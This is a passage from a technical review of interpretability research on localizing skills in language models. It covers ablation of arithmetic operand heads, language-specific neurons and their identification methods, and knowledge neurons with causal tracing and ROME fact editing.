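After the search, they zeroed the top five heads and scored the model on the full test sets. The table gives the intact model's scores and the points lost, with standard deviations over repeated searches. GSM8K tests mathematics, and MBPP tests coding with short programming problems. The general score is the average of four multiple-choice tests.

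| Model | GSM8K intact | GSM8K loss | General loss | MBPP intact | MBPP loss | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.5 | 40.6 ± 6.8 | 1.0 | 58.4 | 11.7 ± 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.7 | 40.8 ± 6.5 | 1.3 | 46.2 | 10.4 ± 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.9 | 22.8 ± 6.9 | 1.0 | 32.2 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 45.8 | 23.3 ± 4.7 | 0.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 ± 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.6 | 60.5 ± 4.4 | 1.0 | 37.6 | 34.9 ± 4.1 | 3.7 |
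| Qwen-2.5-3B | 63.5 | 31.7 ± 9.2 | 0.7 | 53.6 | 49.0 ± 4.3 | 1.8 |

Removing five random heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score by 6.0 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MBPP. The chosen heads have a necessity score of about 0.44 for mathematics and 0.18 for coding, using the formula given earlier. The mathematics result also holds with a different ablation method. Fixing the outputs of the same heads at their means still lowered the score by 36.3 points.

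In Llama-3.1-8B, disabling the five heads found by the exhaustive search of 5,120 tests lowered the coding score by only 20.0 of its 58.4 points. A poor search therefore does not explain the weak coding result in the Llama models. Coding in Llama-3.1-8B depends either on many heads or mostly on other parts of the model.

Removing the mathematics heads of Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score not only on GSM8K but also on a set of plain arithmetic questions, where it fell from 85.3 to 25.1. These questions only require the model to rate given answers, as in the general tests, so the loss can't come from trouble writing out a long solution. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, removing the GSM8K heads lowered the arithmetic score only from 51.7 to 49.7, and the search on arithmetic questions returned five entirely different heads, so the GSM8K heads in this model don't do arithmetic.

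### Two heads that fetch the numbers

Head 21 in layer 16 (L16H21) and head 13 in layer 15 (L15H13) account for most of the mathematics loss in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing only these two lowers the model's GSM8K score by about 35 points. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) had already described heads at the same two positions in Llama-3-8B, the model's immediate predecessor, and explained what they do.

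Researchers gave the model problems such as "226 − 68 =", replaced each component's output with its output on a different problem, and found that very few attention heads mattered. At the final position, where the model must produce the answer, L16H21 attends to the first operand, L15H13 to the second, and L2H2 to the minus sign. Each copies information from there to the final position. With six heads and all the MLP blocks intact, and every other head fixed at its mean output, the model kept about 97 percent of its performance on addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication needed 20 heads to reach 90 percent.

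The calculation itself happens in the MLP blocks. Nikankin and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the answer from the residual stream, and they succeeded only at the final position and only from layer 16 on. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 percent) were enough to produce the answer, and most of these neurons follow a simple rule. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when an operand is even, when a result has a certain last digit, or when the two operands are equal.

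No such rule gives the answer by itself, but several together can. Suppose that for 226 − 68, one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results from 130 to 160, and a third for results that end in 8. Only 158 fits all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, in contrast to a general procedure such as column subtraction.

They matched 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to rules of this kind. Knocking out all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it applies to by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and did less harm to other problems. The loss is only partial because several rules support each answer and some neurons fire on only some of the problems that fit their rule. Knocking out the neurons whose rules fit a given problem did far more damage than knocking out the same number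 of neurons with unrelated rules. This held in all four models they studied, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters. However, the sorting used only rules that people could recognize, so it may have missed patterns that make no sense to them.

Later studies support the same division of labor. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that both operands appear as the top prediction at the final position in 45 to 49 percent of problems, always after an attention stage rather than an MLP block. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how little communication between tokens Llama-3-8B needs to add three numbers. They blocked each position from receiving information about other tokens before layer 15, then let the final position read from the others only in layers 15 and 16. After that, it had to compute the answer without reading from them again.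 The model still solved 99.5 percent of the sums it normally gets right. Accuracy was still 95.5 percent after they removed 59 of the 64 heads in those two layers. The five remaining heads include L16H21 and L15H13, which again attend to the first and second numbers, and one that attends to the third.

L16H21 and L15H13 are therefore better described as a bottleneck for arithmetic than as the place where the model does it. Removing these heads stops the numbers from reaching the thousands of neurons that work on them, but leaves those neurons intact. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) splits the attention of Llama-3.1-8B into units smaller than heads and finds a family of these units that fetch operands, each by several unrelated rules.

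This also explains why the heads that Bair and colleagues found are necessary but not sufficient. Nikankin and colleagues needed only six heads because they kept every MLP block and used bare sums. The pared-down model of Mamidanna and colleagues answered "The sum of 20 and 15 is" as reliably as the full model, but on a two-sentence story about John's and Jane's cookies it got 0.5 percent of the additions right, against 99.8 percent for the full model. It failed just as completely when the sum was part of a line of Python. GSM8K problems are also stories, and understanding them takes other components.

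### What a lower score can mean

Researchers needed other experiments to show what the two operand heads contribute. Nobody has run such experiments on most of the heads that Bair and colleagues list, and some of their results show how misleading the score can be.

Bair and colleagues applied the search to WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top five heads for each subject lowered the scores by only 0.5, 3.2 and 2.6 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the single head L0H14 took the biology score from 64.5 to 23.4, about the level of guessing, while mathematics, coding and reading scores barely changed. The same head is just as important for MMLU, a general knowledge test with the same layout, but makes no difference to a science test called ARC. The researchers suspect that the head helps the model handle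 the question format. If so, removing it may leave the hazardous biology knowledge intact and only stop the model from picking the right option.

The swearing results are open to a similar doubt. Removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the number of swear words in its answers to 12 prompts by 80 percent, and a single head accounted for nearly all of the drop. The count would also drop if the model had become more likely to refuse, even if it could still swear.

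The universal heads, all in the first two layers, are at the other extreme, and Bair and colleagues remove them from their lists and report them separately. Without L1H29, Llama-3.1-8B scores zero on arithmetic questions and on both coding tests. It repeats one sentence of its reasoning over and over, or answers every MBPP problem with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. It can still rhyme and swear as well as before, so the head isn't strictly universal.

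One universal head casts doubt on how the study measures specificity. Removing L0H27 from Qwen-2.5-14B lowers its score by 19.7 points in mathematics and 44.5 in coding, but by only 1.9 on the general tests. L0H27 would look like a coding head if judged only by its effect on the coding and general scores. Removing the same model's five coding heads lowers the general score by 2.2 points, slightly more than removing L0H27 does, and the detailed results give no mathematics score for the model without them. The model chooses an answer on all four general tests, whereas it has to write one on GSM8K and both coding tests. Heads that help with writing any long, structured answer could therefore look specific to coding.

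Removing attention heads can even raise a model's score on a skill. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) raised the arithmetic accuracy of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 70.4 to 83.5 percent by zeroing at most three heads.

### How far to trust the lists

Bair and colleagues checked the lists for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B against a search that tests each head by removing it alone. With 100 tests, the lists included on average only a third of the top five heads from the single-head search. With 300 tests, they included 53 percent. Their explanation is that only two heads matter much, so the other three places go to heads of minor and nearly equal importance. Their lists for other skills are consistent with this, since four search methods all found the same head for coding, the same one for swearing and the same one for rhyming, but had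 almost no other heads in common. The small number of tests per head must also add noise. For some skills, the results vary widely from one search to the next. In Qwen-2.5-14B, removing the swearing heads lowered the count by 32.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 30.2.

The additivity assumption is harder to defend as a description of the model. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used two methods to choose which heads to keep in parts of Llama-3.1-8B for a multiple-choice history test. One was an additive regression, and the other allowed for interactions between heads. At the same number of heads, the method that allowed for interactions consistently preserved more accuracy. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer.

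The effects of removing heads don't seem to be additive, even for the two operand heads. In one run of the step-by-step removals, removing the first head, apparently L15H13, lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1 points. L16H21 ranked at least as high in importance in the search that removes heads individually. If the effects were additive, removing both would lower the score by around 56 points, but the drop is about 35. That makes sense if missing one number is already enough for the model to get a sum wrong.

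The regression finds both heads anyway, because each has a large effect alone. Bair and colleagues also ran ProxySPEX on the mathematics task, limiting it to the three layers around the operand heads to save computation. Removing the heads it found after 500 tests lowered the score by 41.9 points. Removing those found by their own method, after 300 tests over the whole model, lowered it by 41.1 points. Assuming that the heads' effects are additive is evidently good enough for finding one or two dominant heads, but it would probably miss a skill that depends on heads working in combination.

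### Whether larger models localize more

Bair and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that localization is stronger in larger models. On GSM8K, Qwen-2.5-14B lost 23.3 points and Qwen-2.5-7B lost 60.5, partly because the larger model started at 45.8 and had fewer points to lose. As shares of the intact score, the losses still show no consistent increase with size. From smallest to largest, the Qwen models lost 50, 73 and 51 percent, and the Llama models lost 69, 62 and 52 percent, so the smallest Llama model lost the largest share in its family. For coding, the loss depended far more on model family than on size. Every Llama model lost about a fifth of its score, while every Qwen model lost more than nine tenths.

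In support of the claim, a similar proportional loss comes from a smaller part of a larger model, since five heads are 1 percent of all the heads in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.5 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.26 percent in Qwen-2.5-14B. However, the intact 14B Qwen model does worse than the 3B model on both GSM8K and MBPP, although it is clearly better on all the general tests. The most likely reason is that the larger model often gave answers in a form the scoring program did not accept. If so, its losses are weak evidence of where its skills are. With three models per family and none above 14 billion parameters, the question of scale remains open.

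### Heads for retrieval and for learning from examples

Other researchers have found small sets of heads for operations that many skills draw on. One such operation is retrieval, or finding a detail in a long text. The standard test hides an answer among irrelevant passages and counts how often a head's strongest attention falls on the word the model is about to copy. *DySCO* (2026) reports that fewer than 5 percent of heads are retrieval heads by this test. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) gets a similar split without running any text, by measuring how many independent directions each head's weights use to determine where it attends. When the heads that use few directions could attend only to the start of the text and the most recent words, the model quickly lost the ability to find a hidden passkey, while limiting the heads that use many directions had little effect.

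Which heads are identified depends on the test used to find them. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that counting exact copies can miss heads that find a passage by its meaning, which a model must do when it paraphrases.

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) attributed it mainly to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) contradicted this well-known result by comparing induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task. Adding that output to a prompt with scrambled examples can restore the model's ability to do the task. In 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters,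 removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy on 19 in-context learning tasks much more than removing induction heads did.

Earlier work missed this for two reasons. First, it measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th word of a text than the 50th, and by that measure induction heads do matter more in all but the smallest models. Second, function-vector heads typically score higher on the test for induction than 90 percent of all heads, so removing the top induction heads also removes some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt kept those function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than 1 billion parameters did about as much harm as removing random heads. In their smallest model, induction heads and function-vector heads were equally important.

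## Neurons tied to one language

Researchers have also looked for neurons in the MLP blocks that are tied to particular skills. They have most often studied languages, because text in each language is easy to collect and a simple program can identify the language of a model's output. Since 2024, several studies have found small groups of neurons whose removal harms a model's ability in one language far more than in others. These neurons might hold the model's knowledge of that language, or they might mainly determine which language it uses.

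### Ranking neurons by how often they fire

Most of this research builds on one method. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran several models on Wikipedia text in up to seven languages, with 100 million tokens of each, and counted how often every MLP neuron fired. A neuron fires on a token if its activation is above zero. If p_k is the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron fires, the method divides each rate by the sum of all the rates,

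p′_k = p_k / Σ_j p_j,

and takes the entropy of the result:

LAPE = −Σ_k p′_k ln p′_k.

The language activation probability entropy (LAPE) score is low if a neuron fires mostly in one or two languages, and highest if it fires equally often in all of them.

Suppose a neuron fires on 60 percent of French tokens but only 2 percent of English and 2 percent of Chinese tokens. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.64, gives shares of 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125. The entropy of these shares is 0.061 + 0.108 + 0.108, or about 0.28 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron that fires on 30 percent of tokens in each language has three equal shares and an entropy of ln 3, about 1.10 nats, which is the maximum for three languages. Tang and colleagues keep the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy.

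Dividing by the sum discards the overall firing rate, so a neuron with rates of 0.006, 0.0002 and 0.0002 also scores 0.28, although it almost never fires. The method therefore keeps a neuron only if its rate in at least one language is above the 95th percentile of all rates, which is 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. A neuron counts as specific to every language in which it passes this threshold, so a "language-specific" neuron can belong to several languages at once, as Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*.

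### The first removals

In LLaMA-2 70B, the method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Tang and colleagues set one language's neurons to zero at a time and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. Some of the results were:

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
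| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Performance in each language fell most when that language's own neurons were removed, and removing random neurons had little effect. But performance in French fell nearly as much when the Spanish neurons were removed. The team found a similar pattern in smaller models when they measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. They concluded that a model's proficiency in a language depends mainly on a small subset of its neurons.

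English had only 836 neurons tied to it, while every other language had about 5,000 or more. Tang and colleagues guessed that the dominant language of the training data needs fewer neurons of its own.

### What firing rates leave out

A neuron can fire often in a language without the model needing it. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, therefore select neurons by their estimated effect on the output. Their method starts from the model's output score and works backward, dividing the score among the neurons in such a way that the total stays the same from layer to layer. A neuron's share is its relevance. For each neuron and language, they then compute the kurtosis of this relevance over many texts,

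E[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴,

where R is the relevance on one text, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts produce extreme values. Le and Li select neurons with high kurtosis in the target language and low kurtosis in the others. Extreme values on a few texts don't prove that the model needs a neuron, so they check by setting the selected neurons to zero.

In LLaMA-2 7B, removing the Vietnamese neurons found by LAPE raised accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2 to 38.3 percent. Removing those found by CRANE instead lowered it to 22.3 percent, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Removing a random set of the same size lowered it only to 36.0 percent.

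Without the Vietnamese neurons, the model also did worse in other languages. Its accuracy fell from 45.8 to 35.2 percent on an English knowledge test and from 34.7 to 28.2 percent on a Chinese one. Guessing would score 25 percent on these tests, so the model lost about half of its margin above chance in English and two thirds in Chinese. Le and Li describe such neurons as language-selective but not exclusive.

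One part of Le and Li's scoring formula shows how weak the selectivity is. It divides the accuracy lost in the target language by the sum of that loss and the largest loss in any other language, so 0.5 means that another language lost just as much. Their accuracies give 0.58 for the Vietnamese neurons, 0.55 for the English neurons and 0.29 for the Chinese neurons, whose removal lowered accuracy more in Vietnamese than in Chinese. The comparison is rough because each language has a different test. When they removed the same Vietnamese neurons from the chat version of the model, the value rose to 0.80.

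*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a different weakness, which is that a firing rate records only whether an activation is above zero. A neuron whose activation is around 1 in most languages and around 3 in Japanese fires in all of them and gets the highest possible entropy, even though its value clearly distinguishes Japanese. Negative values matter too, because the activation function in these models passes small ones to the rest of the network.

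The new method compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations. For languages k and k′, the overlap is

S(k, k′) = ∫ min(p_k(v), p_k′(v)) dv,

where p_k(v) is the density of activation value v in language k. Identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and distributions with no values in common have an overlap of 0. The method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible, and keeps the neuron if that overlap is below a threshold. The smaller group contains the language or languages the neuron is tied to. Suppose the overlap is 0.9 between English and French, 0.1 between English and Japanese, and 0.2 between French and Japanese. Separating Japanese from the other two gives a largest overlap of 0.2, while any other split gives 0.9, so the neuron is tied to Japanese.

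In Llama-3.1-8B, this method found 2,972 single-language neurons and LAPE found 4,587. The researchers replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. On Wikipedia text, this did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the target language with the new set as with LAPE's. The two sets shared 989 neurons. Removing these raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) in their own languages by an average of 0.265, while removing LAPE's other 3,598 neurons raised it by 0.103. Most of the neurons with selective firing rates therefore seem to matter little.

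Removing the whole new set raised the loss by about 1.2, which more than triples perplexity, and barely affected other languages. This increase is about twice the sum of the increases from removing its two parts separately (the 989 shared neurons and the 1,983 new ones), so each part may partly compensate when only the other is removed. The size of the change to each activation does not explain the damage, because shifting random neurons by the same number of standard deviations raised the loss by only 0.013.

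The results for English cast doubt on the idea that a dominant language needs few neurons. LAPE found 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and removing them did no measurable harm. Removing the English neurons found by the new method raised the English loss by 1.47. Depending on the model, 63 to 72 percent of such neurons have a negative average activation on English text, so a method that selects neurons for frequent firing can't find them.

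Firing rates also depend on where in the neuron they are measured. In Llama-type models, each neuron multiplies two numbers and passes only the product to the rest of the network. LAPE uses the first number, which is positive about a quarter of the time. The product is positive about half the time in every language, so its firing rate does little to distinguish languages. The researchers measured selectivity as the damage to target languages divided by the damage to others. When they used the product instead of the first number, selectivity fell from 22.8 to 3.9 for LAPE and from 273.7 to 97.2 for the new method. A variant of LAPE by Zhang and colleagues, which also rewards a high peak firing rate, had a selectivity of 126.0 with the first number, so a simple correction closes part of the gap between LAPE and the new method.

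### Where the neurons are and which languages share them

In LLaMA-2 70B, language neurons are concentrated at the two ends of the network. The second layer has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four have more than 1,000 each. The internal representations of a sentence and its translations are most similar in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues infer that the early neurons convert each language into a common form and the late ones convert the result back into words. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* that the common form is English.

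Newer models lack the early group of language-specific neurons. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in four models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and found the neurons mostly in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are concentrated in layers 17 to 28 of 32. The share of English in the training data can't fully explain the difference, because it was about 90 percent for LLaMA-2 and about 95 percent for Llama 3.1.

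Related languages share many of these neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish have 290 in common, about three quarters of each language's set. Languages with their own scripts have more of these neurons and share fewer with languages in the Latin alphabet. Tibetan has 1,492, Hindi 781 and French 269. The model is unlikely to be better at Tibetan than at French, so the number of neurons is a poor measure of how well it handles a language.

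Shared scripts may explain some of the overlap between languages. The distribution-aware method also assigns 93 percent of the Chinese neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to another language, usually Japanese, which uses many of the same characters. Removing the few neurons tied to Chinese alone raised the Chinese loss by 0.01. Removing the 232 neurons tied to both Chinese and Japanese raised the Chinese loss by 1.24 and the Japanese loss by 0.92.

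Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested the role of script. They converted sentences in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters, searched for language neurons again with LAPE, and compared the results with the neurons found for the original scripts. The overlap, measured as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, was usually below 0.3. The neurons for romanized text also had almost no overlap with the English neurons. The separation persisted in models of 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate romanized text fairly well.

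Scrambling the word order changed the sets much less. For languages with distinctive scripts, the overlap between the neurons for normal and scrambled text was often above 0.7. Neurons that handled a language's grammar would probably react more strongly to scrambled sentences. However, these results concern neurons selected by firing rate, and the distribution-aware method might select neurons that depend less on script.

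### Separating culture from language

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, used the same entropy score to look for neurons tied to a culture. They replaced the Wikipedia text with proverbs, survey statements about values, social norms and similar material from six cultures. They kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, then removed those that LAPE had assigned to the culture's language.

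Across four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, an average of 56.7 percent of the culture neurons remained. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the remaining neurons raised perplexity about 76 percent as much as removing all the culture neurons did. The rise was mostly limited to texts from the same culture.

This suggests that culture and language are partly separable, but the study's design allows another explanation. Each culture in the study has its own language, and the language neurons were identified using encyclopedia articles. A neuron that responds to colloquial German but not to encyclopedic German would be counted as a neuron for German culture. Comparing two cultures that share a language, such as Germany and Austria, would be a better test. The study also measured only perplexity, so it doesn't show whether a model without these neurons knows less about a culture or would express different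 values.

### Parameters that several languages need

A search for selective neurons passes over those that every language needs, since equal activity in all languages gives the worst possible score. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, looked for such a shared core among the individual weights of six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They trained copies of each model further on English, Chinese or French novels and calculated the importance of every weight θ for a language L:

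I_L(θ) = |θ| × Σ_t |∂ℒ_L/∂θ_t|.

Here ℒ_L is the loss on text in that language, and the sum runs over the training steps t. A weight scores highly if it is large and if small changes to it would strongly affect the loss. Cui and colleagues added up the scores for the three languages and set the top 1 percent of weights to zero, taking the same share from every layer and type of component.

This destroyed the models' ability to use language. The perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B on an English test rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, whereas picking tokens at random from its vocabulary would give about 150,000. Simple classifiers trained on the damaged model's representations were also worse at recognizing sentence structure in all three languages.

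Cui and colleagues also set the top 1 percent of weights for each single language to zero. This did much less damage, and the model's representations of the three languages stayed clearly separate, whereas removing the core had made them overlap. The study's main purpose was to compare the models with brain activity in 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the core reduced the models' ability to predict this activity by 60 percent. Removing one language's weights had a smaller effect, which was strongest for native speakers of that language.

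The difference in damage does not show how much of a language's processing is shared, because the two sets of weights were ranked differently. The core contains the weights with the highest total importance. A weight's score for a single language is its percentile rank in that language minus its highest rank in the other two. A weight at the 60th percentile for French and the 20th for the others scores 0.40, while one at the 99.9th for French and the 99.5th for the others scores 0.004. The language-specific sets can therefore contain many weights that matter little to any language.

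The core could be a set of weights that almost every skill depends on, rather than one specific to language. Cui and colleagues did not test whether the model could still do arithmetic or write code without it, and a model that can no longer produce sensible text would probably fail at those too. The universal heads that Bair and colleagues found have a similarly broad effect.

### Whether the neurons hold a language or select it

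The evidence suggests that language neurons mainly select the language a model reads and writes, while most of the ability to use it lies in parts that languages share. Steering experiments, which switch neurons on instead of removing them, support this most directly. LLaMA-2 70B often answers in English when asked a question in another language. When Tang and colleagues raised the Indonesian neurons to their usual average activation, the share of Indonesian questions it answered in Indonesian rose from 40 to 99 percent. The grade GPT-4 gave the content hardly changed, from 4.16 to 4.28, so the model could evidently write Indonesian already.

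Gurgurov and colleagues tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer six everyday questions in a different language from the one they were asked in. They set the neurons of the question's language to zero and added the target language's average activations to its own neurons. This worked in 42 percent of cases with the most selective 1 percent of neurons and in 55 percent with the top 5 percent. The method worked better for languages that are common in training data, such as Chinese and German, so steering cannot make up for a language the model has barely learned. When they turned off the English neurons, the model sometimes answered English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. As they turned off more languages, it switched to others, including Thai and Vietnamese.

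Switching into English and switching out of it seem to depend on different neurons. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, 68 English neurons with positive average activations switched output into English 96 percent of the time, but switched it from English to another language only 15 percent of the time. The same number of English neurons with negative average activations switched output from English to another language 76 percent of the time.

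Some of the damage from removals also looks like a failure to select the right language. Tang and colleagues turned off LLaMA-2 70B's neurons for Simplified Chinese, then asked it in Chinese to describe standing on top of Mount Everest. Its answer made sense, but it was in Traditional Chinese characters and repeated the first sentence in English. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Verma and colleagues replaced the activations of neurons tied to Hindi in its own script with those neurons' average activations on English text, and the model began to write fluent English.

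This affects how to interpret perplexity, the most common measure in these studies. A model that wrongly assigns high probability to English will predict Hindi text badly even if it can still process Hindi. Reading tests, which require comprehension but hardly any writing, show less damage. Removing the distribution-aware neurons from Llama-3.1-8B more than tripled perplexity, but lowered accuracy on reading questions in the affected language by only 4.9 points on average, or 22 percent of the margin above guessing. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points on school mathematics problems, where the model has to generate its own answer.

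If the neurons tied to a language held the ability to use it, training or activating them should help a model apply what it has learned in another language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, tested this by training models on a task in one language and testing them in another. Results on logical inference and question answering did not improve when they changed the activations of the target language's neurons during the test, or when they trained only the neurons of one or both languages.

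Gurgurov and colleagues disagree, reporting modest gains for many pairs of languages, which they credit partly to adding to activations instead of replacing them. But the gains were most consistent in translation and question answering, and mixed in inference and multiple-choice reading. One would also expect better translation scores if steering mainly stopped the model from answering in the wrong language.

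Le and Li's Vietnamese neurons fit this account least well. Without them, LLaMA-2 7B did no better than guessing on the Vietnamese reading test, so they do seem to contribute to understanding the language. But removing them also cut the model's margin over guessing by half in English and by two thirds in Chinese, so they probably belong largely to the parts of the model that several languages share.

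## Where facts are stored

Researchers looked for neurons tied to single facts before they looked for neurons tied to a language. Facts are convenient to study because each has a subject, a relation and an object, such as Canada, capital and Ottawa, and the model's answer is a single word that is right or wrong. A researcher can hide the subject to see whether the answer disappears, or try to make the model give a false object. Early results suggested that each fact is stored in a few neurons or layers, but later work has cast doubt on most of these findings.

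### Knowledge neurons

The idea of knowledge neurons comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied BERT-base, an early model that fills in missing words and has 36,864 MLP neurons. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and scored every neuron by

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα.

Here w̄ is the neuron's normal value, and P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron is set to a fraction α of that value. The integral adds up the changes in P as the neuron goes from zero to its normal value, so the score is how much the probability of the right answer would fall if this neuron alone were set to zero. They kept neurons that scored more than a fifth of the top score for most phrasings of the same fact.

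Dai and colleagues selected an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Pairs of facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 neurons, and pairs with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29 percent, which is a modest drop if those neurons hold the fact. The number of neurons is small partly because the researchers adjusted a threshold until the average was between two and five. When they tried to change facts by editing these neurons, the new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4 percent of cases.

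*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT, it picked out one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but seldom changed which word the model predicted. The method therefore finds small sets of neurons for grammatical patterns as readily as for facts. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP blocks store patterns in how words go together, which they don't consider knowledge.

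### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for facts with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the sentence "The Space Needle is in the city of" and GPT-J, an open model of 6 billion parameters. It takes three runs:

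1. The model reads the sentence normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001.
3. The researcher keeps the noise but restores the original state at one token and one layer, lets everything after it recompute, and records the probability again.

The tracing effect is the share of the loss that comes back:

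(p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised).

If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499/0.922, or 0.54. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where the model's internal state contains enough information to produce the answer.

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 percent. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 raised it by 8.7 percentage points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs raised it by up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs by only 1.6. They inferred that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve the fact while the model processes the subject's name, and that attention later copies it to the end of the sentence. But the figures for MLP and attention outputs come from restoring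 ten neighbouring layers at once, about a fifth of the model, because restoring the output of a single MLP block generally had a negligible effect.

To test their account, they developed rank-one model editing (ROME), which rewrites one fact by changing one matrix. They treat the second weight matrix W of an MLP block as a memory that turns a key k into a value v. The key is the pattern of neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the value is the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. They search for a value v* that makes the model give the new answer, then replace W with

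Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Multiplying Ŵ by the subject's key k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, estimated from keys in Wikipedia text, keeps changes to other stored associations small.

In 7,500 tests on GPT-2 XL, edits that replaced a true fact with a false one made the false answer more probable than the true one nearly every time with the original prompt, and 96.4 percent of the time with rephrased prompts. The edits left most facts about similar subjects unchanged. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers that tracing had highlighted, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

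The edits changed less than they first seemed to. If a model has learned that Canada's capital is Rome, it should also say that Rome is the capital of Canada, and a change to what a dentist does about a toothache should also apply to tooth pain. Niu and colleagues found that ROME did poorly on both kinds of test. The edited layer may still hold something about the fact, since a model may store the two directions of a relation separately, as Meng and colleagues believed. Later experiments undermined the inference that a fact is stored where an edit succeeds, although Hase and colleagues, who ran some of them, still consider causal tracing informative about where a model's internal states carry a fact.

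### Why a successful edit does not prove storage

Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing for each fact individually rather than averaging over many. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine layers. Many facts had their strongest tracing effect outside layers 4 to 9, which researchers usually edit, for instance in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. Yet editing worked just as well for those facts. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

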